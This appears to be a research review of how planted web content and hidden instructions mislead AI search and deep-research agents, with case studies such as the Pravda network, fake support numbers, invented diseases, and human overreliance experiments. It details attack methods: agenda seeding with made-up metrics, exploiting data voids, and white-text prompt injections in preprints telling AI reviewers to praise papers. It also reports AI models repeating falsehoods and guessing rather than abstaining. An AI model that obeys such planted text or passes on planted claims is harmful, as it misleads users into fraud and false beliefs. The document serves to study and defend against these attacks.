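The fake evidence misled only some models more often, but it made all ten worse at recognising what was wrong with the source. The warning helped Kimi K3 a lot and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. With the warning, models used about 25% more tokens on average, and graders found the answers of all ten less useful, though by no more than 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2.

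The warning made the models check more. The share of runs in which they looked up a brand and read new evidence from an independent page rose from about 2% to 17%, so most runs still contained no independent check. That share was the same in all three versions, yet warned models recommended the fictitious brand in 29% of runs after bare claims and in 39% after claims with fake evidence. More checking is therefore not enough if the model gives the result too little weight.

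### Changing what the agent looks for

A planted page can supply a false statement, and if an agent reads it early, it can also redirect the rest of the research, because the agent revises its plan as results come in. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FORGE* on gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, using GPT-4.1 for writing and o4-mini for planning. For each of 25 questions, they prepared up to five documents that together seemed to support one misleading narrative. If the agent adopted part of that narrative in its plan, it would search for more on the subject and find more of the planted documents.

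With five documents competing against real web results, the contamination score reached 26.4%. This is not a success rate. Pan and colleagues extracted 30 claims from each report, marked those that matched a claim in the planted documents and divided their total weight by the weight of all 30. A plain factual claim has a weight of 4, and a claim that frames how the reader should understand the topic has a weight of 8. Suppose a report contains 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, and 5 of the framing claims match. The score is then

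(5 × 8) / (20 × 4 + 10 × 8) = 40/160 = 25%

although only a sixth of the claims match. The researchers chose the weights themselves. The planted documents also start from uncontroversial premises, so some matching claims may well be true. The comparison between topics is more informative than the score itself. Forecasts of future trends scored 35.1% and comparisons of methods 14.2%, perhaps because a structured comparison leaves less room for a misleading storyline.

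Luo and colleagues attacked the plan more subtly, using a method they call agenda seeding. They invented products in 20 categories, with one clear winner in each. Three planted pages then presented a made-up performance measure as important and reported that a mediocre product did well on it. None of the pages claimed that this product was the best overall or contained instructions for an AI. The team compared this with three pages of ordinary generative engine optimisation, which means writing web content so that AI assistants will find, cite or recommend it. Those pages only praised the mediocre product. In a third condition, the same pages also contained a hidden instruction to recommend the product.

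| Planted pages | Mediocre product ranked first, well-covered topic | Mediocre product ranked first, thinly covered topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Praise | 0% | 6% |
| Praise with hidden instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Made-up performance measure | 16% | 28% |

The agents cited the pages of praise in nearly every run, but most other sources contradicted those pages and the agents followed the majority. No source contradicted the made-up measure, because nobody else had heard of it, and at least 96% of the reports included it, even when it did not decide the ranking. The lack of contradicting sources may also help explain why a single false document did so much damage in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Many of the false conclusions tested in that study concerned methods or results that don't exist, and few web pages deny the existence of something nobody has heard of. A question that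 few reliable pages cover is called a data void, and a product category with little coverage comes close to one.

The usual defences did badly against the made-up measure. In two of the three models, with both levels of coverage combined, the mediocre product came first in 20% of undefended runs. A detector for hidden instructions caught pages that contained them, but it made no difference to this attack, which used none. Discarding searches that strayed from the original question didn't help either. Telling the agent to trust only independently confirmed claims reduced the attack's success to 8.8%, but it also reduced how often the agent picked the right product when there were no planted pages, from 100% to 86% of runs, mostly because the agent became reluctant to pick anything. Luo and colleagues' own method, which labels pages the agent found by following up a single source's idea, kept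 that figure at 100% but only reduced the attack's success to 15%.

Pan and colleagues had more success keeping the agent to its question. Their defence repeated the original question whenever the agent planned its next step. The contamination score fell from 38.5% to 18.3% and the reports became more useful, though they tested only ten questions. Luo and colleagues instead deleted searches that looked too different from the original question, so the failure of their defence doesn't rule out Pan and colleagues' method.

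### Does more searching, or a stronger model, protect the user?

More searching often helps. Bi and colleagues tested two models and found that both recommended fictitious brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they answered from the results of one search. This held with or without the warning, although the models became little better at explaining why a source was unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied when false documents arrived. Documents that arrived before the research began led to a false conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% for those that arrived just before the agent started writing, apparently because later research displaced some of the early falsehoods.

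This protection disappears if the planted page determines what the agent searches for. Luo and colleagues' agents ranked the mediocre product first in 10 of 80 runs with three rounds of searching, and in 5 of 80 with only one. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but there is no sign that extra rounds helped. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, deeper research left the contamination score roughly unchanged, but openly slanted framing gave way to ordinary-looking factual claims, which a reader is probably less likely to question. Extra searches are much more useful when the agent looks for reasons to doubt a claim than when it follows up the claim's details.

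A stronger model may give better protection, but the evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more resistant, and in the tests by Bi and colleagues, switching on explicit reasoning cut the rate of bad recommendations from 48% to 38% for Kimi K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B. But general ability predicts resistance poorly. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores twice as high as Intern-S1-Pro on a broad index of model performance. It adopted fewer false conclusions than Intern-S1-Pro when running DeerFlow, but had the highest rate of the three models when running WebThinker. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted fake evidence more often than Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each of those rates comes from at most 120 questions, so the order could easily change.

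### How far the simulations carry over to live products

Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of such attacks, covering work up to September 2026, and found none that had poisoned a commercial deep-research product from start to finish. The obstacle is ethical, because a researcher would have to publish the false material on the real web, where other people might find it. Evidence about live chatbots therefore comes mostly from real campaigns and journalists' tests.

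Zhang and colleagues' simulations leave out several things that could stop an attack. For example, moderators may delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it, or the page may drop in the rankings before anyone asks about the topic. The simulations did use real search results, so their overall rates of 22 to 37% are more realistic than those from tests that guaranteed the agent would see the page. But the rates apply only to GPT-4o-mini and three open-source agents, on topics chosen for their vulnerability.

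Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial product. They gave their documents to Google's Gemini Deep Research through a feature for adding sources, with its normal web search on. It endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three. When the documents came from institutions of low authority, the rate was 8%. The test shows that a commercial agent can accept a credible falsehood, but not whether it would have found the document by itself. Gemini may also be more likely to accept material that a user supplies than a random web page.

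Citations give a rough idea of how exposed the commercial products are to edited pages. When Zhang and colleagues put their 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% of its citations were to user-generated pages, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling an Xfinity subscription 19 times. OpenAI Deep Research cited only three such pages among 748 citations. It may read these pages without citing them, but if it avoids them, the attack that worked on the open-source agents would have far fewer chances to influence its reports.

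Dong and colleagues also tested a search agent on the live web without adding any content to the web. They asked the agent 1,000 health questions, with and without access to search. Searching changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment based on anecdotes or poor websites. The agent used a small model, Qwen3-8B, so a leading product might do better.

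## Who has planted false information for chatbots, and did it work?

Propagandists, fraudsters, journalists and scientists have put false material online where chatbots could find it, and chatbots have repeated some of it. It is hard to say how often. A campaign meant to change chatbots' answers may fail, even if its pages end up in a training set. People writing about the best-known campaign, a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda, often treat its size as proof that it works.

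### What the Pravda network is for

The Pravda network, whose name is Russian for "truth", started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only repost stories from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts 150 domains. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions.

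The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated from a sample that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, and its accounts on X average 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators probably aimed the articles at machines. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with propaganda in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* also argues that the operators don't need readers if automated programs collect their content.

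This evidence is circumstantial. NewsGuard also cites John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow and told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own fake news sites, and NewsGuard does not claim that he runs the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls it almost certain that the network is meant to influence AI models. That may be right, but a contractor paid per article would also produce millions of pages that nobody reads.

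### How often did chatbots repeat its claims?

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, for example that Volodymyr Zelensky had spent Western military aid on a mountain retreat once frequented by Hitler. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

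NewsGuard wrote that the network had "infected" Western AI tools, but its own figures don't show that the false answers came from the network. About 151 answers repeated a false claim. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda story, and some of those refuted the claim, so at least 95 of the false answers contained no such link. Some of those answers may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources. But because the network copies its stories, a chatbot could have found the same falsehood on the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. It could also have repeated the false premise of a misleading question.

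In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged the result. On 22 April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

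| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two teams found fairly similar citation rates, but their rates of false answers differ more than sixfold. So they disagree more about how chatbots handle Pravda's claims than about how often chatbots find its pages.

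Much of that disagreement probably comes from the prompts. In a third of its prompts, NewsGuard deliberately tried to get the chatbots to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues did not set out to test this, and they included three easy questions about falsehoods that other news outlets had already refuted. But the chatbots also repeated falsehoods in reply to ordinary questions. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten said yes and cited Pravda articles.

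The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping repeated falsehoods together with claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. That is too harsh, because under NewsGuard's rules an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation counts as a "debunk". Their more serious complaint is that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor a detailed coding scheme. NewsGuard also withheld the results for individual chatbots, so nobody can check whether the four that both teams tested did better than the other six.

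The Harvard study's false answers also fit poorly with the grooming theory, because most came from Gemini, which rarely, if ever, cited the Pravda network. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, which works out at 14 of the study's 21 false answers. Nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot.

### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. All 34 answers with Pravda links were replies to narrow questions. Fourteen were among the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts (about 9%), and 20 were among the 160 answers to the prompts that matched obscure Pravda stories (12.5%). None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained Pravda links.

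This is good evidence about when chatbots cite such pages, but weak evidence that nobody is manipulating them. A planted page is most likely to work on a subject that no reliable source covers, such as the performance measure that Luo and colleagues made up. Flooding the web with stories can fill many of these gaps, called data voids, without predicting which questions people will ask. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because its operators mass-translate pro-Kremlin content whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That suggests the operators don't choose their targets carefully, but an untargeted campaign can still benefit from a data void.

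The chatbots often handled the citations badly even when they did not endorse the claim. Only four of the 34 answers used Pravda links to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented the network as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which could easily lead a reader to think that journalists still disagreed about the claim. Just one of the 30 identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

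The study is also limited because its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, which can represent only a small part of what the network publishes. Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok gave differing verdicts on the same question only 3 to 4% of the time, so most repetitions added little new information.

Later tests do not suggest that the problem has grown. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time. This figure combines false answers with failures to respond, so it should be compared with 52% in the first audit, not 33%. Different questions could account for some of the fall. When the German broadcaster NDR tested 30 questions in 2026, chatbots cited the Pravda network in answering two of them.

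*A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* (2026), by the former CIA officer Vinci, still cites NewsGuard's research for the original claim that chatbots regularly gave users the network's propaganda, although the evidence for that claim has weakened. NewsGuard's analysts wrote the test prompts themselves, around known falsehoods, so its figures don't measure how often ordinary users come across the network. Most users probably never ask such questions.

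### Pravda pages in the training data

Citations show what a chatbot found while answering, but not what the model had already learned. DFRLab therefore searched Common Crawl, a web archive used to build many training datasets. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a directory that makes it easy for automated programs to collect every page.

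The increase is striking, but the quantity is still small. Even if a single monthly crawl contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up 0.002% of its roughly 2 billion items. NewsGuard has traced 207 false claims to the network. If the archived pages covered only those claims, and covered them evenly, each claim would have about 190 pages, whereas Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to teach a model one false fact. The comparison is rough because the claims also appear in other languages and on the sites that Pravda copies.

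DFRLab nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future answers. It cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment did not test false claims. Developers also filter pages from Common Crawl before training models on them.

The researchers could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda network. They needed a base model, one that had not been trained to act as an assistant, because that training hides what a model has memorised. The one they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. They tested it on other propaganda instead, giving it the opening sentences and checking whether it could continue the text.

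It reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. But it could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

Technical accidents can also affect whether planted material reaches a chatbot. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, distributes Chinese state media through websites that load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so it saved only empty pages from these sites. The group's press releases did not have this problem, and Llama reproduced one, about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

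These results show that a model can memorise a propagandist's text. They are weaker evidence of what an assistant would tell a user, since a model can complete an RT article from its first sentence and still reject the article's claim when asked about it directly. Nor does a failure to recite an article rule out influence, because a model might absorb a claim from hundreds of articles without being able to recite any of them.

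False claims can also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in many language editions, including 28 links in the Bashkir edition and 25 in the Tatar. Most led to a Crimean news site that was the network's first version. A link alone doesn't put a false claim in an article, but an editor who cites a Pravda page may have copied the claim too, and it looks more respectable on Wikipedia.

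### False customer-service numbers

Fraudsters need much less from a chatbot. They don't have to change anybody's political views, only to get one telephone number into an answer.

In September 2026, researchers at the Israeli firm Vigilance Security described a campaign they call Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), scammers post fake support numbers for well-known companies on social media and on government and university websites. They also use reviews, PDF files and fake support pages. Some numbers contain odd characters that help them get past filters but that AI systems can still read. When a site deletes a post, an archived copy may remain online.

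Someone who wants to cancel a flight asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews for the airline's phone number and gets a planted one. A professional-sounding agent answers and charges far more than the airline would, or asks for card details. The researchers called some of the numbers and reached people who behaved this way, according to *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Kurir. The researchers found tens of thousands of pages with fake contact details, login links or software updates, but nobody knows how many people have been deceived by them.

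The researchers' system detected attacks on at least 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. This is the security firm's own count, not an independent census, as IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out. It includes every brand the system found scammers targeting, whether or not a chatbot gave out a false number for it. The researchers have documented examples of chatbots doing so, but coverage of their work gives no success rate.

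Gizmodo reported that the security firm Aurascape had separately found planted support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google AI Overviews. So there is little doubt that the method works at least sometimes, although both firms work in AI or computer security and may benefit from alarm about it.

### How Google and OpenAI answered

The Vigilance researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, but only the researchers' account of the exchange is public. They say Google told them that misleading AI answers fall outside its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people for reporting security flaws. They say OpenAI closed the report because it could not reliably reproduce the results, since a model's answers vary.

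Google's reply is defensible but narrow. Nobody had broken into its systems, and a rule about which reports earn a reward doesn't mean that the company ignores fraud. But a victim would hardly care whether the false number came from a software flaw or from a web page. The Ukrainian outlet Фокус, in *Никогда не спрашивайте у ИИ эту информацию*, quotes a spokesperson who told Wired that Google's spam protections were very effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews. That claim is hard to assess without knowing how many scams get through.

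OpenAI's reply is weaker, because answers that vary are exactly what makes this fraud hard to catch. Suppose a chatbot gives the planted number in 2% of its answers. The chance that a tester who asks 20 times never sees it is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

so two testers in three would find nothing wrong. If 100,000 customers asked the same question, about 2,000 would still get the scammers' number. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that a failure to reproduce an answer says little about whether the fraud is profitable. A repeated test that measured how often the number appeared would be more informative.

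The companies whose names the scammers used were not much more helpful. Most of those the researchers contacted replied that the problem was not theirs to fix because their own systems had not been breached.

### Fake shops and disguised advertising

Chatbots also send people to fake websites. The company Podqi tested this with questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products or whether they ship abroad. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 15% of Perplexity's answers included a risky site, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers or used the names of defunct ones, and others sold knock-offs.

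Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If Podqi asked each chatbot the same number of questions, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. The problem was worst for smaller brands, which probably have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

Podqi's test doesn't show that the owners of these sites were targeting chatbots. Criminals were building fake shops to fool search engines long before people used ChatGPT for shopping advice. Microsoft has better evidence of such targeting. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*, Microsoft's researchers saw criminals adapt their search-engine tactics to AI tools. Chatbots then recommended imitation download pages for HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo, two popular PC utilities. People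 who used those pages installed malware that gave the attackers access to their computers. It is unclear how the criminals got the chatbots to mention the pages.

Legitimate companies also want chatbots to mention them, and generative engine optimisation is not dishonest in itself. A manufacturer that publishes a clear table of specifications helps both the chatbot and the customer. Optimisation becomes manipulation when the writer hides who paid for the text, makes false claims or poses as an independent reviewer. The attempts to plant content on a supplements forum appear to have been manipulative in this way.

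Paid text can get into a model. Glassbridge's websites carry press releases for paying advertisers, and DFRLab found that Llama, when given a company's name, could supply the phone number and web address from one of these releases. A false support number could presumably enter a model in the same way, and deleting the original post would not remove it from the model.

It is less clear how much disguised advertising influences chatbots' answers. Simulations by Luo and colleagues and by the Cornell Tech team suggest that getting a mention is much easier than getting recommended over well-documented rivals. A mention may be all that the advertiser of a small hotel or an unknown supplement wants. Vinci says that politicians are already changing AI models' answers about them by shaping the content the models pick up, but this is a claim in an opinion article, not a measurement.

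### Demonstrations and protest

Some of the clearest evidence comes from people who invented a claim to see whether chatbots would repeat it. In 2026 a BBC journalist wrote on his own website that he was a champion hot-dog eater, and ChatGPT repeated the claim to other users. He said the whole thing took 20 minutes. Landymore cites the case as a sign of how easy such manipulation is.

The silly subject makes this example good evidence, because nobody had written about the journalist's hot-dog eating before, and a chatbot that mentioned it must have got the claim from him. A chatbot that repeats one of Pravda's stories may have got it elsewhere, since the same falsehoods circulate on many other sites. The demonstration is much weaker evidence about well-covered subjects. The journalist would have had far more trouble convincing a chatbot that Berlin was the capital of France than planting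 a claim on a subject that only his own page covered.

Researchers in Sweden did something similar with medicine, inventing an eye condition called bixonimania and uploading two fake papers about it to a preprint server, where scientists share work before peer review. Nature reported in 2026 that chatbots then described the condition as real. An invented disease is also a perfect data void, but a more worrying one, because a person with sore eyes might be told about it after asking only about their symptoms.

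Other people plant falsehoods as a protest. Members of one Reddit group post false claims so that AI models will pick them up. Unlike a journalist who publishes the result, they have no reason to correct the record afterwards. People who read the posts may also believe them.

### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

Some scientists have tried to influence AI systems with hidden commands instead of false claims. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding such commands in 17 preprints by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had used white text or tiny print to tell AI tools to review the papers favourably. The commands, a form of prompt injection, could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot instead of reading it. One academic defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who did that.

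The defence would be more convincing if the hidden text had asked for something harmless but recognisable, such as a particular odd phrase. An instruction to write only praise would catch a lazy reviewer but also benefit the author. Nikkei's discovery proves that authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but not that any of the 17 papers got a better review. Фокус also mentions security researchers who found that text hidden in an email can appear in an AI summary as though it were reliable.

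### Which campaigns have the best evidence?

| Case | Motive | What the planter had to do | Subject | Evidence that it changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably political influence | Run about 150 domains and repost millions of articles | War and politics | Chatbots cite it at times, but its share of the blame for false answers is disputed |
| Dark Sourcery | Money | Post thousands of items a day, mostly on other people's sites | Customer-service contacts | Documented examples, no success rate |
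| Fake shops | Money | Imitate a retailer's website | Brands, especially small ones | Risky sites in 4 to 15% of answers in one test |
| BBC demonstration | Journalism | Publish one false page | The journalist himself | Clear, but a single case |
| Invented disease | Research | Upload two fake papers | A condition nobody else had described | Clear, but a single case |
| Hidden instructions in papers | Better reviews | Add a line of invisible text | The author's own work | Attempts only |

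Larger operations have not clearly had more influence. The Pravda network is by far the largest in the table, yet its effect is among the hardest to establish, while a single web page was enough to get chatbots to call a journalist a hot-dog champion. The difference is mainly due to the subject. Newspapers, governments and fact-checkers have written a great deal about the war in Ukraine, and a chatbot can find their pages as easily as Pravda's.

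What counts as success also depends on the motive. Someone who plants a falsehood about Ukraine gains very little if chatbots repeat it in 5% of answers to questions that few people ask, but a scammer whose phone number appeared in 5% of answers about a major airline's customer service could make a good living.

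## What happens to people who let AI read and reason for them?

A false answer does little harm if the user notices the mistake. If they don't, they may be overrelying on the AI, which means accepting an answer they would have rejected after checking it. Overreliance is hard to observe in everyday use because a researcher would have to know which answers were wrong and what each user would have thought without the AI. Psychologists therefore run experiments in which they decide when the AI makes an error.

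### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test to 1,372 people across three experiments. Each question on the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

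In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some of them with a chatbot. Those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in this experiment and in the third one, which added money and feedback for some participants. The figures include people who never opened the chat.

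| | Solved without a chatbot | Solved when the chatbot was right | Solved when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, getting a wrong answer from it lowered their chance of solving the puzzle by about 27 percentage points.

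People with a chatbot also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without one. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because they solved about 51% of the puzzles instead of 46%, using a chatbot that was right about half the time. But their confidence rose by more than twice as much as their accuracy, and those who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

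Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73% of cases, rejected its advice and found the right answer in 20%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7%. Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from these answers, so someone who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. The experiments therefore show that people follow wrong answers, but not that they stop thinking. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the theory behind the work as showing that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, a much broader claim than seven puzzles can support.

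### When an answer is always available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI changes how often people admit that they lack an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Few websites describe such details, so the language model the researchers used was almost always wrong.

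In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the second experiment, access to AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The advice had much the same effect when people hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Evidently, a model that guesses when it should abstain can lead its users to do the same.

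Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They were used to assistants that answer many factual questions correctly, and had no particular reason to suspect that the AI would do badly on questions about film costumes. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the same questions right, apart from the hardest one. A confidence of 76 may have been a fair estimate of how reliable AI usually is. The experiments are better evidence that people can't tell when a question is beyond an AI's knowledge than that they were foolish to ask.

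### Does money or feedback make people more careful?

Paying people to be accurate helped a little. In three of the film experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with AI available, this incentive raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, 11% to 16% and 7% to 14%. When participants could choose whether to consult the AI, the incentive led them to do so somewhat less often. But even when reminded of the stakes before every question, they declined to answer only 8% of questions, compared with 41% for people with the same stakes and no AI.

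These participants lost money on average, with or without AI, because fewer than half of their answers were right. They would have done better to decline every question. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested made the same mistake when the penalty for an error was three points or more.

Feedback seems to matter more than money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students were told the correct answer after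 each conversation.

| Fifth question | Chatbot's record in the first four | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| One the student was unsure about | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

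The first two rows come from experiments with 123 and 128 students, and the last two from the conversation groups in a third experiment with 420 students. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Students' trust was high from the start, and they lost it only when they found out the chatbot had misled them. Even then, most changed their answers to questions they felt unsure about, although the researchers estimate that about 40% would have changed such an answer anyway.

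Shaw and Nave combined the two remedies in their third experiment. Some of its 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20% in the control group. But they were also much more accurate than the control group when working without the chatbot. Compared with working alone, getting a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 19 points among participants with money and feedback, and by about 12 points in the control group. Chance could explain this difference, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that wrong answers did less damage to the participants who were paid and given feedback.

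People who ask an AI assistant to summarise a report rarely get this kind of feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't know, and that the consequences of bad advice may appear late or have several possible causes. Someone who relied on a false summary in a meeting may never find out that it was false.

All these experiments exaggerate some aspects of ordinary use. The chatbots were wrong far more often than a good assistant would be, and the one in the experiments by Jones and colleagues tried to deceive people. It also did this through conversation. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a one-line statement of the answer, the share of confident students who changed their minds fell from 42% to 17%. A short summary without reasons may be easier to resist than a chatbot that argues back.

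### Do citations make people more careful?

Citations should help, because they give readers a way to check an answer. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how people respond to them in an experiment with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some saw an answer with links to sources, and others saw it without. The links were valid for some of the first group and broken, wrong or invented for the rest. Participants rated the answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness.

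Links increased participants' trust, and invalid links increased it as much as valid ones. Participants were also more willing to share an answer with links. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and those who had not worked in technology. Colour highlighting that showed how certain the AI was reduced trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. A company that wants its product to seem reliable therefore has a reason to display links and hide the AI's uncertainty.

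*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that people trusted answers with citations more, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Unlike the previous experiment, though, it found that people trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. The type of bad citation may explain the difference. A random citation can look irrelevant at a glance, whereas an invented one may have the title a reader expects. If so, readers can catch clearly irrelevant citations but not the plausible invented ones that language models tend to produce.

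People's stated trust in AI is also an imperfect guide to how they act. Li and Aral found that participants trusted the same text slightly less when they believed AI had produced it, though this result did not hold up in one robustness check. In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, students said that the consistently wrong chatbot made more errors than the consistently right one, yet they followed both equally often. When people describe themselves in a survey as sceptical of AI, that is therefore weak evidence that they will reject a wrong answer.

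### How often do readers open the source?

The best evidence comes from browsing records. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed data from 900 US adults who let an app record the websites they visited in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

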